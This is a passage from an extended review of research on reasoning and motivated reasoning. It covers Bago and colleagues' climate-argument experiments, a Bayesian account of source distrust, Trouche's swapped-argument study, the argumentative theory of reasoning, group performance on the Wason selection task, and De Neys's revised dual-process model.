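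Deliberation did increase the influence of prior belief (b = −16.2 and −14.1, both far beyond chance). Bago and colleagues scored belief from −1 for firm denial to 1 for firm acceptance. For each one-point increase in belief, time to think lowered people's ratings of arguments against warming, relative to arguments for it, by a further 16 or 14 points. The next table shows the results for particular groups, where "believers" accept human-caused climate change and "deniers" don't.

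| Effect of having time to think | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Believers, arguments against warming | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| Deniers, arguments against warming | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republican believers, arguments against warming | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republican deniers, arguments against warming | +14.3 | +13.8 |
| Believers, arguments for warming | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| Deniers, arguments for warming | +3.1 | +0.3 |

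Deliberation had opposite effects on the ratings of Republicans who believed in climate change and Republicans who didn't, which is hard to explain by party loyalty. But it made no reliable difference to anyone's ratings of the arguments for warming, which none of the theories predicted.

Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard the arguments for warming and formed opinions of them. They asked another 4,733 people how familiar each argument was. The arguments for warming averaged 53 out of 100 and those against averaged 42. Deliberation tended to strengthen the influence of prior belief more when an argument was less familiar (r = −0.64). Bago and colleagues argue that if people think in order to defend a belief, they should do it most where the belief is strongest, which is presumably on familiar ground. That isn't decisive, since people may not need to think about a familiar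 argument if they already have a rebuttal.

Some of the apparent effect of thinking could also come from the deadline, which left less time to read. If people need 28 seconds on average to read an argument, many in the hurried group probably didn't finish, especially when the argument was new to them and they had dots to remember.

Republicans still agreed more with arguments against warming than Democrats with the same measured beliefs, although the difference was only borderline significant in the second study (p = .051). Time to think didn't reliably widen or narrow this gap. This result counts against the thesis that partisan bias comes from deliberation, but it also doesn't support the corrective model's prediction that deliberation reduces the bias.

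*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) reports a British experiment in which people saw two fictitious studies, one in which stricter regulations cut carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they raised them. Here too, people's existing views of such regulations biased how they read the data, and numeracy didn't affect the size of the bias. But more numerate people more often noticed that the two studies had opposite results.

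Bago and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show why prior belief gained influence. People with time to think may have looked for excuses to keep their opinion, or they may have honestly compared a new claim with what they knew. Either would produce the same ratings. The researchers favour the second explanation because people also draw on their beliefs when they reason about syllogisms unrelated to politics, so the effect can be explained without a special motive for political subjects.

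### An honest reason to distrust a source

Researchers who study opinions on climate change now take seriously the possibility that people want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. James Druckman and Mary McGrath reviewed the evidence in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) and concluded that it fits this explanation as well as it fits motivated reasoning. Cruz and Carpenter (2024) discuss the same possibility for messages about climate policy in *The Roles of Identity- and Belief-Driven Motivated Reasoning and Source Credibility*.

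People can disagree about a source just because they started with different beliefs, as Anna and Ben did with the test of open-mindedness. Suppose Clara is 90% sure that a claim, H, is true, and then hears a source deny it. She thinks the source is 50% likely to be reliable, in which case it tells the truth. Otherwise it answers at random, denying H half the time whether or not H is true.

If H is true, only an unreliable source would deny it, and the chance of a denial is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If H is false, a reliable source would certainly deny it and an unreliable one might, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. So for Clara, by Bayes' theorem,

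probability that H is true = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.3 = 75%

The source can only be reliable if H is false, so

probability that the source is reliable = (0.1 × 0.5) / 0.3 = 17%

David thinks H is only 10% likely, and otherwise agrees with Clara about everything. When he hears the same denial, his belief in H falls to about 4%, and

probability that the source is reliable = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) = 0.45 / 0.7 = 64%

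Clara and David trusted the source equally at first, and their trust in it now differs by 47 points. Yet they gave its evidence the same weight, since its denial cut the odds of H to a third for both of them, from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 1 for Clara and from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 27 for David. Researchers therefore learn more about bias by measuring whether people's beliefs moved, as Guess and Coppock did, than by comparing how people rate a study.

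The same calculation works for mixed evidence. Say a second source, which Clara and David again think is 50% likely to be reliable, says that H is true. Clara returns to 90% and David to 10%. Clara now thinks there is a 60% chance that the source that agreed with her is reliable and a 7% chance that the other one is, and David thinks the reverse. Their ratings of the sources look like those of Lord and colleagues' students, but both are as confident in H as they were at the start. On this simple model, honest reasoners could have given the 1979 ratings but wouldn't have polarised. Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian reasoners can polarise in principle if they disagree about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true.

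### When distrust becomes a mistake

People can distrust a source for a good reason and then misuse that distrust. Clara, who is 90% confident in a claim, may lower her estimate that a source is reliable to 17% because it denies the claim. If she then uses that 17% to decide how much the denial should change her mind, she counts her prior belief twice, first in judging the source and again in weighing its denial. Her confidence falls only to 87%, when it should have fallen to 75%.

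The mistake is small the first time, but it adds up. If three independent sources of this kind all deny H, Clara should be only 25% sure of H. If she counts her belief twice each time, she will still be 70% sure. If she dismisses each source entirely, she will stay at 90% however many contradict her.

Bago and colleagues can't say whether their participants did this. They asked how far people agreed with each argument but measured belief in climate change only once in each study, so they don't know how much the arguments changed that belief.

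What people want to be true can also affect their reasoning earlier, by shaping their prior beliefs. Kahan points out on the Cultural Cognition Project website that when a motive shapes both people's prior beliefs and how they treat new evidence, they will seem to rely only on their beliefs. If so, controlling for prior belief may remove part of the effect of politics. Bago and colleagues accept that party may have influenced their participants' beliefs long before the experiment, for example through the news they followed. Their results count against the idea that party loyalty influences people again when they stop to think about an argument, but not against the idea that it helped form their beliefs.

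### What people already know

In research on news headlines, deliberation has made people more accurate. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, found that people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true political headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. In an experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), people first judged headlines under time pressure while remembering a pattern, then judged them again with time to think. The second time, they believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before, and the gap between supporters of the two parties had not widened. These results fit the corrective model almost exactly.

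The most likely reason for the difference from the climate experiment is that people already knew enough to recognise that the headlines were false. Bago and colleagues describe the political stories in that research as "blatantly false". Someone scrolling quickly may believe a headline claiming that the president has banned Christmas, but anyone who stops to think will realise that presidents can't do that, and that they would have heard about it elsewhere. The bat-and-ball problem is similar, because people who get it wrong know enough arithmetic to solve it.

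Few people have knowledge of this kind about the climate. To see what is wrong with the argument about warm Roman summers, a reader would have to know whether those summers were warm all over the world or only where the researchers looked, and how the study compares with the rest of the evidence. Most people can't find this out by thinking longer. They can only ask whether the claim fits what they already believe, which helps those whose beliefs are right and misleads the others. With time to think, deniers in the climate experiment moved further from the scientific consensus, while believers moved closer to it, perhaps only because they disliked the argument's conclusion and not because they had spotted the flaw.

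If so, the headline and climate results are two outcomes of the same process, in which people with time to think bring their judgements into line with what they know. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it, because none of them varied what people knew. Headlines also differ from long scientific arguments in other ways. A better test would be to teach some participants about the climate first, and then see whether time to think helped them more than the others. Bago and colleagues expect teaching to work in the long run, and cite evidence that information about climate change can raise acceptance of it. If people instead used what they learned to defend their party, teaching would push Democrats and Republicans further apart.

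## People who reject their own arguments

In most of the experiments so far, people judged arguments that researchers had written. In everyday disputes they also have to judge their own reasons, and they seem to do this much less strictly.

### The swapped argument

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as somebody else's. They recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems, each with five possible answers and one premise left unsaid. This invented problem has the same form as one of theirs:

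> A library owns atlases, among other things, and none of its atlases may leave the building. What can you say for sure about the library's books?

The unstated premise is that atlases are books, so the right answer is that some of the library's books must stay in the building. Two tempting wrong answers are that all of them must stay and that nothing follows.

In the first phase, participants chose an answer to each of five problems and wrote down their reasons. In the second phase, they saw each problem again with a reminder of their answer and a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant, and they could change their minds. On four of the problems the reminder was true. On the other one, the researchers attributed to them an answer they hadn't given, and presented their real answer and the reasons they had written a few minutes earlier as the other participant's.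 The false reminder showed the most common wrong answer to people who had been right, and the right answer to people who had been wrong.

Afterwards the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. They excluded everyone who said yes, along with a few people who had switched to a third answer. In the first experiment, this left 108 people, 60 of whom had rejected their own argument. The table also includes a second experiment. The last three rows cover only people who did not notice the swap.

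| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

In the second experiment, people first gave a quick, intuitive answer, which they could change after writing down their reasons. Only 23 of 164 did, and people dropped right answers about as often as wrong ones (13% against 17%). Those who later missed the swap solved the critical problem 53% of the time when they answered quickly, 43% after writing down their reasons and 64% after judging their own argument as another person's. Practice can't explain the final improvement, because seeing the problem a second time hadn't helped. Writing down reasons seems to have produced mostly rationalisation.

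Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that people who missed the swap weren't paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the critical problem noticed the swap, compared with 41% of those who hadn't, so the analysis leaves out many of the better reasoners. But people answering at random would have rejected good and bad arguments equally often, and those who missed the swap didn't.

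About four in ten people who had the right answer gave it up for a wrong one because they believed the wrong one was theirs. That looks more like loyalty to one's own side than careful judgement. In the second phase, the researchers attributed the right answer to people who had been wrong, and some of them may simply have recognised that it was right. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed another group who saw their own argument correctly labelled, next to the same alternative answer. The experiments show fairly clearly that people accept reasons from themselves that they wouldn't accept from others, but they don't show how much of the change comes from better judgement.

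### Reasoning as a way to persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber had predicted this pattern. In *Why do humans reason* (2011), they proposed that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. People depend on information from others, who can mislead them. Arguments help because a listener can check them without trusting the speaker.

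In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he only tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't running this morning.

On this theory, it makes sense for people to be biased when they produce arguments, since making an opponent's case doesn't help persuade them. It also makes sense for them to be lazy. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn with Sarah because it would shorten his commute. Sarah could reply that it would lengthen hers, that she has had the longer commute for years, or that the new route would take her through a rough area. It is easier for Martin to wait and answer the objection she raises than to prepare for all of them. Listeners, however, lose out if they accept bad arguments or reject good ones, so they should be both demanding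 and objective.

Objective listeners should also judge an argument the same way no matter who makes it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect trust to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. In an experiment they report, people judged equally strong arguments alike, whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. It also made little difference to the Missouri students who expected to sit the new exam whether the proposal came from a national commission or a school class.

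The table compares the theory with the corrective model, which is about individuals and gives discussion no special role. The model's entries for discussion are based only on the assumption that discussion makes people think more.

| Situation | Corrective model | Argumentative theory |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone about one's own quick answer | More thought removes some errors | More thought mostly supplies reasons for the answer |
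| Judging an argument one disagrees with | More thought helps, as it does elsewhere | People are at their best |
| Discussion among people who disagree | Some benefit from the extra thought | Large benefit, because each side examines the other's arguments |
| Discussion among people who agree | Some benefit from the extra thought | Little benefit, and views may become more extreme |

The theories differ most in the first row. In the second experiment, writing down reasons did not correct any mistakes, as the argumentative theory predicts. But in Isler and Yilmaz's much larger study, people who had to justify their answers in writing did slightly better than the control groups, so producing reasons can help people catch at least a few of their own mistakes.

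### Four cards and a group

The strongest evidence for the benefits of discussion comes from the puzzle with four cards that show A, D, 3 and 7. Psychologists call it the Wason selection task, after Peter Wason, who introduced it in 1966. The rule, that every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other, has the form "if P, then Q". Only a card with P but not Q, here an A without a 3, would break it, so only the A and the 7 are worth turning over.

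| Visible side | Could the hidden side break the rule? | Turn it? |
|---|---|---|
| A (P) | Yes, if the number isn't 3 | Yes |
| D (not P) | No, because the rule covers only cards with an A | No |
| 3 (Q) | No, because an A would fit the rule and any other letter is allowed | No |
| 7 (not Q) | Yes, if the letter is A | Yes |

People who turn over the 3 are probably reading the rule backwards, as if every 3 needed an A. This is the same mistake as concluding that roses are flowers because both need water.

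Moshman and Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved the task alone, while 70 to 80% solved it after discussing it in small groups. Other researchers have found smaller gains. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite two experiments in which discussion raised the figure, from 9% to 50% in 2007 and from 20% to 63% in 2016.

### Did one member solve it for the rest?

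A group needs only one able member if everyone else copies that person's answer. This can't explain most of Moshman and Geil's result. If 9% of people solve the task alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.91⁵ = 38%

A group would need about fifteen members for the chance to reach 75%. Massolo and Traversi also report, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), that some of their groups solved the task although no member had solved it alone. Those members must have worked it out together.

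The arithmetic is less helpful for the 2016 experiment. If 20% of people can solve the task alone, 67% of groups of five would include someone who can, which is close to the 63% observed. One person in such a group may well have had the answer first, which leaves open whether the others understood it or just went along.

Several findings suggest that people who changed their answers in groups understood the arguments. In 2014, Trouche, Sander and Mercier found that arguments explained the success of groups better than members' confidence did. On puzzles like the bat and ball, people who read an argument for the right answer were equally likely to accept it however sure they had been of their wrong answer. If people simply deferred to whoever seemed most confident, the most confident people should have been the hardest to persuade.

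People who copy an answer also can't argue for it well. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers told people the right answer to a reasoning problem and asked them to convince someone else. None of them admitted that they had taken the answer on trust, and they made up bad arguments instead. Logical arguments, by contrast, can pass through a long chain of people without loss, because each person who understands one can reproduce it.

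The card task suits this kind of persuasion because its answer is easier to check than most political arguments. Anyone who has missed the 7 can see why it matters as soon as someone asks what would happen if there were an A on the back.

### Groups that share a belief

Syllogisms with believable conclusions are a harder test for groups, because every member is tempted by the same mistake. Massolo and colleagues gave Argentinian students eight syllogisms, half with believable conclusions. They had 119 students work alone and 120 work in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer. One of the invalid syllogisms was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion doesn't follow, because every writer could be a famous woman who doesn't act.

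The groups judged valid arguments better than individuals did (81% correct versus 68%), but not invalid ones (70% versus 74%). They did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, at about 50% versus 61%. Massolo and colleagues suggest that members who all believe the conclusion look for a situation in which both it and the premises are true, and that several people find one more easily than one person does. Nobody has a reason to look for a situation in which the conclusion is false.

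The difference may be less reliable than it looks, because the researchers apparently counted each group's answer once for every member, treating 120 people as independent when there were at most 40 groups. The result doesn't depend on people being unable to learn from discussion, since the groups did improve on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Massolo and Traversi had 115 students answer the same kind of problem alone and then in groups. Alone, 51% correctly judged the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If one correct member were enough, about 97% of groups of five should have judged these arguments correctly (1 − 0.49⁵), but only 44% of the groups did. Massolo and Traversi still conclude that the truth generally won in their first study, because every group that answered correctly had a member who had been right alone. This is weak evidence, since nearly every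 group had such a member. With only two possible answers, many of those members had probably guessed, so they had no argument to convince the others with.

In Massolo and Traversi's second study, 111 students judged syllogisms about abortion. They got 67% right alone, 77% in groups and 73% when they answered alone again afterwards. The majority's opinion predicted the groups' answers better than the presence of one member who had been right, as one would expect if people were defending a side. But groups did better than individuals on invalid arguments with conclusions they favoured (75% against 62%) and worse on invalid arguments with conclusions they opposed (65% against 77%). If groups relax their standards for conclusions they share, these results should have been the other way round. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members with different views challenged each other, but 92% of the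 students supported abortion, and about two-thirds of the groups had no member who opposed it.

Older research found that discussion can make like-minded people more extreme, which psychologists call group polarisation. This seems to contradict the idea that people reason well together, but Mercier argues that his theory predicts it, because when everyone agrees, arguments for the shared view pile up and nobody examines them. His reply makes the theory harder to refute, since it now covers both groups that improve and groups that get worse. The theory can still be tested, because researchers can find out whether people disagree before the discussion starts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025) entry on reasoning and argumentation says people reason well together when they have common incentives but disagree. The Argentinian studies were not a good test of this, because nearly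 all the students were on the same side.

### Other people's arguments about politics

A more serious objection is that people often judge other people's arguments badly on contested subjects. In the 2024 follow-up to the Finnish experiment, participants failed to recognise most of the strong arguments for the other side. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) lists many other studies in which people rated arguments for their own views more highly. People who spend longer on opposing arguments, as Edwards and Smith's students did, are demanding but not necessarily objective.

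Mercier replies that people can judge an argument fairly and still not change their minds. Sarah may accept that the Brooklyn flat would shorten Martin's commute and still prefer Soho. She then thinks of objections, and if Martin isn't there to answer them, she may become surer of her choice. If so, conversation should change people's minds more than a written message does. Mercier cites evidence that messages promoting flu vaccination mostly fail, but discussion with experts increases support for it. The Open Encyclopedia entry adds that conversations with chatbots can have large and lasting effects on attitudes.

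This explains well why people resist messages, but not why they underrate them. Edwards and Smith's students were asked to rate only how well each conclusion followed from its reason, and they still gave lower ratings to arguments they disagreed with. Mercier lists as an open question whether prior belief biases the evaluation itself. Conversations may also be more persuasive simply because they give people more information than a single message does.

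If people are lazy only with arguments they agree with, as the theory holds, they should be better at telling good arguments from bad when they disagree. That happened with the 1983 syllogisms, where validity made much more difference when students doubted the conclusion. But in one analysis of everyday political arguments, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that the more strongly people believed a claim, the better they distinguished good arguments for it from bad ones. This result depended on the statistical method, so it isn't decisive, but it doesn't support the theory.

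In later research, Deans-Browne and Singmann found that prior belief affected people's ratings of everyday arguments more than argument quality did. FORRT lists one successful replication, led by Deans-Browne. Participants preferred arguments that fitted their beliefs, but they also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority.

### Whether reasoning evolved for this

Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim is open to doubt even if people do judge their own arguments too kindly. In *What is the Function of Reasoning*, the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci objects that their case assumes, without a proper defence, that people benefit from making others believe whatever they themselves believe. He argues that this assumption is false. Someone who wrongly believes that a berry is safe to eat, for instance, gains nothing by persuading the rest of the family.

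Mercier would presumably answer that persuasion only has to be beneficial on average. Speakers get more messages across than they could by relying on trust, and listeners who check the arguments can accept useful messages they would otherwise have rejected. This shows how both sides could gain from arguing, but not that reasoning evolved for this purpose rather than for solving problems individually.

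People might be lenient with their own reasons simply because the intuition that produced an answer also makes the reasons for it feel right. This would fit the corrective model, in which a strong feeling of rightness stops people from checking. Disagreement could then be one thing that prompts them to check. Trouche and colleagues didn't report how long people spent on their arguments in each phase, so participants may have thought harder about their own argument when it was presented as someone else's.

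To separate the two theories, researchers would have to give people equal time to examine the same argument, labelled as their own or as another person's. If the label still made a difference, the amount of deliberation couldn't explain it. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a more modest change to the corrective model, namely that whether a second look removes an error depends partly on whose argument people think it is. For puzzles with a checkable answer, people are probably more likely to find a mistake by showing their reasons to someone who disagrees than by going over them again alone. For politics, the evidence is much weaker, because the person who disagrees is often defending a side too.

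## What the cases say about the division into two kinds of thinking

The table lists a verdict on each of the corrective model's four predictions for each of the seven cases. "Untested" means that no experiment in that case tested the prediction directly.

| Case | Haste or load increases errors | Reflective people err less | Errors are quick and unhesitating | Deliberation reduces motivated reasoning |
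|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Mixed: a deadline increased belief bias, but most right answers came at once | Mostly held | Mixed: wrong answers were confident, but so were right ones | Mixed: bonuses for accuracy didn't help |
| Textbook fallacies and arguments for one's own side | Failed, in weak tests | Untested | Failed: errors took as long as correct answers, or longer | Untested |
| Slippery slopes | Mixed: extra thought lowered ratings of weak arguments, but nobody tried strong ones | Held, if a high rating is an error | Untested | Untested |
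| An expert's endorsement | Mixed: distracted people relied on whatever was short | Mixed: a small effect that one large study missed | Untested | Untested |
| Tables of data | Untested | Held | Untested | Mostly failed: numerate people were about as partisan as others |
| The death penalty and climate change | Mixed: time to think helped with headlines but not with climate arguments | Mixed | Failed: people spent longest on the arguments they underrated | Failed |
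| One's own arguments, and groups | Mixed: writing down reasons corrected few answers | Untested | Untested | Mixed: discussion removed some one-sided errors and added others |

The prediction about reflective people did best. The prediction about motivated reasoning did worst, without a single clear success.

Deliberation helped most when people could check an answer against something other than their opinion of the conclusion, as with the false headlines. It did little when people didn't know how to check, as with the bat and ball, or when they had been right from the start, like most of those who solved the syllogisms. It strengthened people's prior views when they had nothing else to check against, as with the climate arguments. People also need a reason to check, and believing that an argument is someone else's can give them one. This explanation was fitted to existing results, and hardly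 any of the experiments varied what people knew, so it still needs to be tested.

### Do the features go together?

Accounts of the two kinds of thinking usually describe intuition as fast, effortless, unconscious and automatic, and deliberation as slow, effortful, conscious and controlled. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features don't reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh make the same objection in a commentary on De Neys's *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). They point to fast processes that people carry out on purpose, fast ones that use up mental resources, and spontaneous ones that take effort. For example, a skilled typist decides to type a word but pays no attention to the keys, so the typing is controlled in one sense and automatic in another.

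The seven cases contain similar mismatches. Edwards and Smith's students took a long time over the arguments they underrated. In the 2024 experiment on arguments for one's own side, fair and biased answers took about equally long. If speed, effort, awareness and control don't always occur together, evidence about one doesn't settle the others.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that six features with two values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but a theory that groups them into two fixed bundles allows only two of those combinations. They also argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Someone who accepts a believable conclusion follows the rule "accept what I believe", and someone who looks for a counterexample follows another. On this view, belief bias is a conflict between rules, and explaining it doesn't require two kinds of thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson had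 made much the same argument about persuasion.

Evans and Stanovich concede that the features line up only roughly, that the lists misled people, and that intuition follows rules in the sense that a computer could imitate it. But two processes can both follow rules and still work by different mechanisms. They also think it unfair to demand that 62 of the 64 combinations of features never occur, because no theory in psychology could meet that standard. They define intuition as autonomous and deliberation as using working memory to handle suppositions. Other features, such as speed, are only correlates, so a case that lacks one doesn't count against the division.

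Supporters of the division also cite evidence beyond the conflict between belief and logic. People of higher cognitive ability resist belief bias better, but in one study they did so only when they were instructed to reason logically. Brain scans show activity in different areas when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief, including regions of the right prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with self-control.

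Someone who believes in a single process can explain all this by saying that some rules take more effort than others and that people fall back on the easier ones. Brain scans don't refute that, since a harder rule could well engage more of the brain. Evans and Stanovich find the explanation implausible, while De Neys thinks there is no good evidence that fast and slow thinking differ in kind rather than degree. The dispute matters less for everyday arguments than it seems to, because someone who rejects the division can restate all four predictions with "more effort" in place of "deliberation".

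However, the theory makes fewer predictions under the narrower definition. The prediction about mental load still follows almost directly, since a task that fills working memory should hinder deliberation but not intuition. A deadline is a poorer test, because people can deliberate quickly. Reflective people should do better only if they are motivated to use their abilities. The definition no longer includes speed or confidence, so it doesn't predict whether errors are quick, and it doesn't mention wishes. To recover the other predictions, the corrective model has to assume that on conflict items, intuition produces the tempting answer and deliberation produces the right one.

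### Answers that only deliberation can reach

De Neys uses the term "exclusivity" for the assumption that when a shortcut and the correct standard disagree, people can reach the correct answer only by deliberating. Intuition can still be right in other cases, as when an adult knows without thinking that 2 + 2 = 4.

There is little evidence for exclusivity, the idea that right answers come only from deliberation. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people who solved a syllogism had usually been right within the first few seconds. De Neys also cites a very large study of classic reasoning problems by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which limiting people's ability to deliberate lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. If right answers depended on deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further.

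A defender of exclusivity can reply that no deadline or memory task blocks deliberation completely. De Neys accepts this, but notes that nobody has said how many seconds, or how much spare working memory, a person needs in order to deliberate. He concludes that experiments can never refute exclusivity outright and can only make it look less and less likely.

De Neys therefore relies mainly on a logical objection to the corrective model. Suppose Maya reads an argument that a bypass saved lives because road deaths fell in the year after it opened, and her intuition is that the argument is good. On the corrective model, she should start deliberating if her intuition conflicts with the conclusion she would reach by deliberating. But she can't know that conclusion until she has deliberated.

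A low-effort check doesn't solve Maya's problem. If the check can find the better answer, that answer never needed hard thinking, and if it can't, she has nothing to compare her intuition with. A separate monitoring system would have the same trouble, because it would have to wait for deliberation to produce an answer. Deliberating all the time alongside intuition doesn't work either, because it would waste working memory on easy questions and, as Evans and Stanovich put it, the fast horse would have to wait for the slow one.

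One could consistently claim that people deliberate only when they have no intuition or when someone tells them to. This would explain all the people who accept the argument about the bypass, but not those who work out unaided that the ball costs 5 cents.

### Competing intuitions

De Neys solves the problem by dropping exclusivity, the assumption that the better answer can come only from deliberation. If that answer can also come to mind as an intuition, Maya can sense a conflict without deliberating first. The revised model has five steps.

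1. A problem or argument triggers one or more intuitions. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mostly on how much practice has tied that response to that kind of problem.
2. The person registers, without effort, how close the two strengths are. If I₁ and I₂ are the strengths, the uncertainty is U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|. Two equally strong intuitions give the maximum, 1.
3. If U stays below a threshold, the person gives the stronger answer. If U rises above it, the person starts to deliberate.
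4. Deliberation changes the strengths. The person may suppress one intuition, work out a new answer step by step, or look for reasons to keep the answer they have.
5. The person goes on until U falls below the threshold again, and then gives whichever answer is now stronger.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7. Maya supported the bypass, so her urge to accept the argument is strong (0.9), and her sense that deaths go up and down anyway is weak (0.3). Omar also supported the bypass, but he teaches statistics, so his doubt is stronger (0.75). The table, which uses invented numbers, shows Maya's case and then three ways Omar's deliberation could go.

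| Situation | Accept | Reject | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya reads the argument | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | She accepts it at once |
| Omar reads the argument | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.85 | He starts to deliberate |
| Omar recalls that deaths also fell where no road was built | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | He stops and rejects it |
| Or he recalls how dangerous the old road was, and his doubt fades | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | He stops and accepts it |
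| Or he looks for a reason to accept it and finds none | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.95 | He keeps thinking |

Maya feels slightly unsure but not unsure enough to think again. That would explain why people often seem to sense a problem with an answer and give it anyway. The model also explains why right answers to syllogisms can come immediately, and why fair and biased judgements of political arguments can take equally long. In the model, someone with an intuition of strength 0.9 for their own side and a competing one of 0.3 answers as quickly as someone with those strengths reversed.

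It is less able to explain another finding from the 2024 experiment. Uncertainty should be higher when an argument's quality conflicts with the side it supports, so conflict items should take longer, but they didn't. Uncertainty may have risen without reaching the threshold, but nobody measured the strengths or the threshold, so this explanation is untested.

De Neys offers the formula for U as a first attempt, and doubts that two intuitions of 0.1 should cause as much uncertainty as two of 0.9. One suggestion is to multiply U by both strengths. Two intuitions of 0.9 then give 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and two of 0.1 give 0.01. But this gives an uncertainty of 0 to the people who most need to think. Someone who has no intuition, because the question is completely new to them, gets 0 where the original formula gave 1, and someone with a single weak intuition and no rival to it also gets 0.

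The account of where intuitions get their strength is plausible but, as De Neys acknowledges, has little direct evidence. Schools teach ratios, so many adults should have some intuition that raw counts mislead. Yet during the pandemic many people concluded that Covid-19 vaccines were unsafe because more vaccinated than unvaccinated people were in hospital. They did not account for how many more people had been vaccinated, which is the same mistake as counting the patients whose rashes cleared up. Few people get years of practice in asking whether an expert is speaking outside their field, so on this model the correct intuition about many everyday arguments should be weak. One commentator, Magda Osman, wants the model extended to social and political questions, and De Neys agrees that the field has relied too heavily on artificial puzzles.

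The model also leaves out wishes, but they are easy to add. Another commentator, Miroslav Sirota, suggests that motivation and the drawbacks and benefits of thinking could change the threshold directly. Suppose Maya's threshold is 0.7 for arguments she likes and 0.3 for those she dislikes. An argument against the bypass might trigger "reject" at 0.9 and "accept" at 0.3. The uncertainty is still 0.4, but that is now above the threshold. She deliberates about an argument she was already inclined to reject and probably comes up with objections, roughly as Edwards and Smith's students did.

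### Objections to the new model

Several of the 34 commentaries the journal published on the article came from researchers on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, who felt that De Neys had reinvented part of their work. Newman and Thompson point out that the feeling of rightness already explains when people start to deliberate, because a weak feeling prompts a second look. De Neys replies that this doesn't explain why the feeling is weak when nothing outside the person signals a mistake, and that a competing intuition is the best explanation. The reply is fair for answers like 10 cents, which come easily and have no obvious flaw. But the philosopher Keith Frankish notes that a single weak intuition, or none at all, can also prompt deliberation, so people could sometimes start deliberating even if exclusivity were true.

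Ackerman and Morsanyi object that the model would leave people "doomed to think forever" under lasting uncertainty. In Ackerman's own model, people demand less confidence as time passes and limit how long they will spend. They may also give up and say that they don't know. De Neys accepts that the model they criticize needs a similar stopping rule. In an argument, someone who can't settle whether Roman summers were warm everywhere will stop thinking about it at some point, probably with whichever view they held before.

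Grüning and Krueger ask what happens when several intuitions favour the same answer. They imagine John choosing between a cupcake, which is sweet (an intuition of strength 0.8), and an apple, which is tasty (0.6) and healthy (0.5). He chooses the cupcake if only the strongest intuition on each side counts, but the apple if the strengths add up, by 1.1 to 0.8. The same question arises when a speaker gives one good reason and an opponent gives nine poor ones. If people add up the strengths of arguments, a long list of weak ones can outweigh a strong one without anybody thinking carefully. That would fit the finding that people who don't examine a message are often persuaded by its length.

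Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek doubt that the competing intuition has anything to do with logic, since people may reach the right answer just by matching words. De Neys thinks it unlikely that people in so many areas have learned a cue that only happens to go with the right answer. Two further papers by Handley's group in 2025 strengthened the objection, at least for syllogisms and similar arguments. The objection does not refute the model, which requires a second intuition but not a logical one. But if the second intuition often points to the wrong answer, the model no longer explains how people catch their mistakes.

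Frankish would give intuition an even larger role. People do long division by laying out the numbers so that each step is a small sum they can do at a glance. Frankish thinks all deliberation works this way, by breaking a hard problem into pieces that intuition can handle. De Neys finds the idea appealing but doesn't yet see a way to test it. If Frankish is right, Walton's critical questions would break up the task of judging an argument in the same way. That would also explain why deliberation so often fails to help. A person who asks "is this source reliable?" and answers by gut feeling has deliberated but ended up with the belief they started with.

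Oaksford suggests that a single system of reasoning produces both answers, and that the "biased" one can be correct given what the person believes. Even 10 cents is a step toward the solution. If x is the price of the bat and y the price of the ball, then x + y = 1.10 and x − y = 1.00, and subtracting gives 2y = 0.10. People who answer 10 cents have found 2y and forgotten to halve it. That would explain the sense that something is unfinished, but not why so many people kept the answer after reading that it was wrong.

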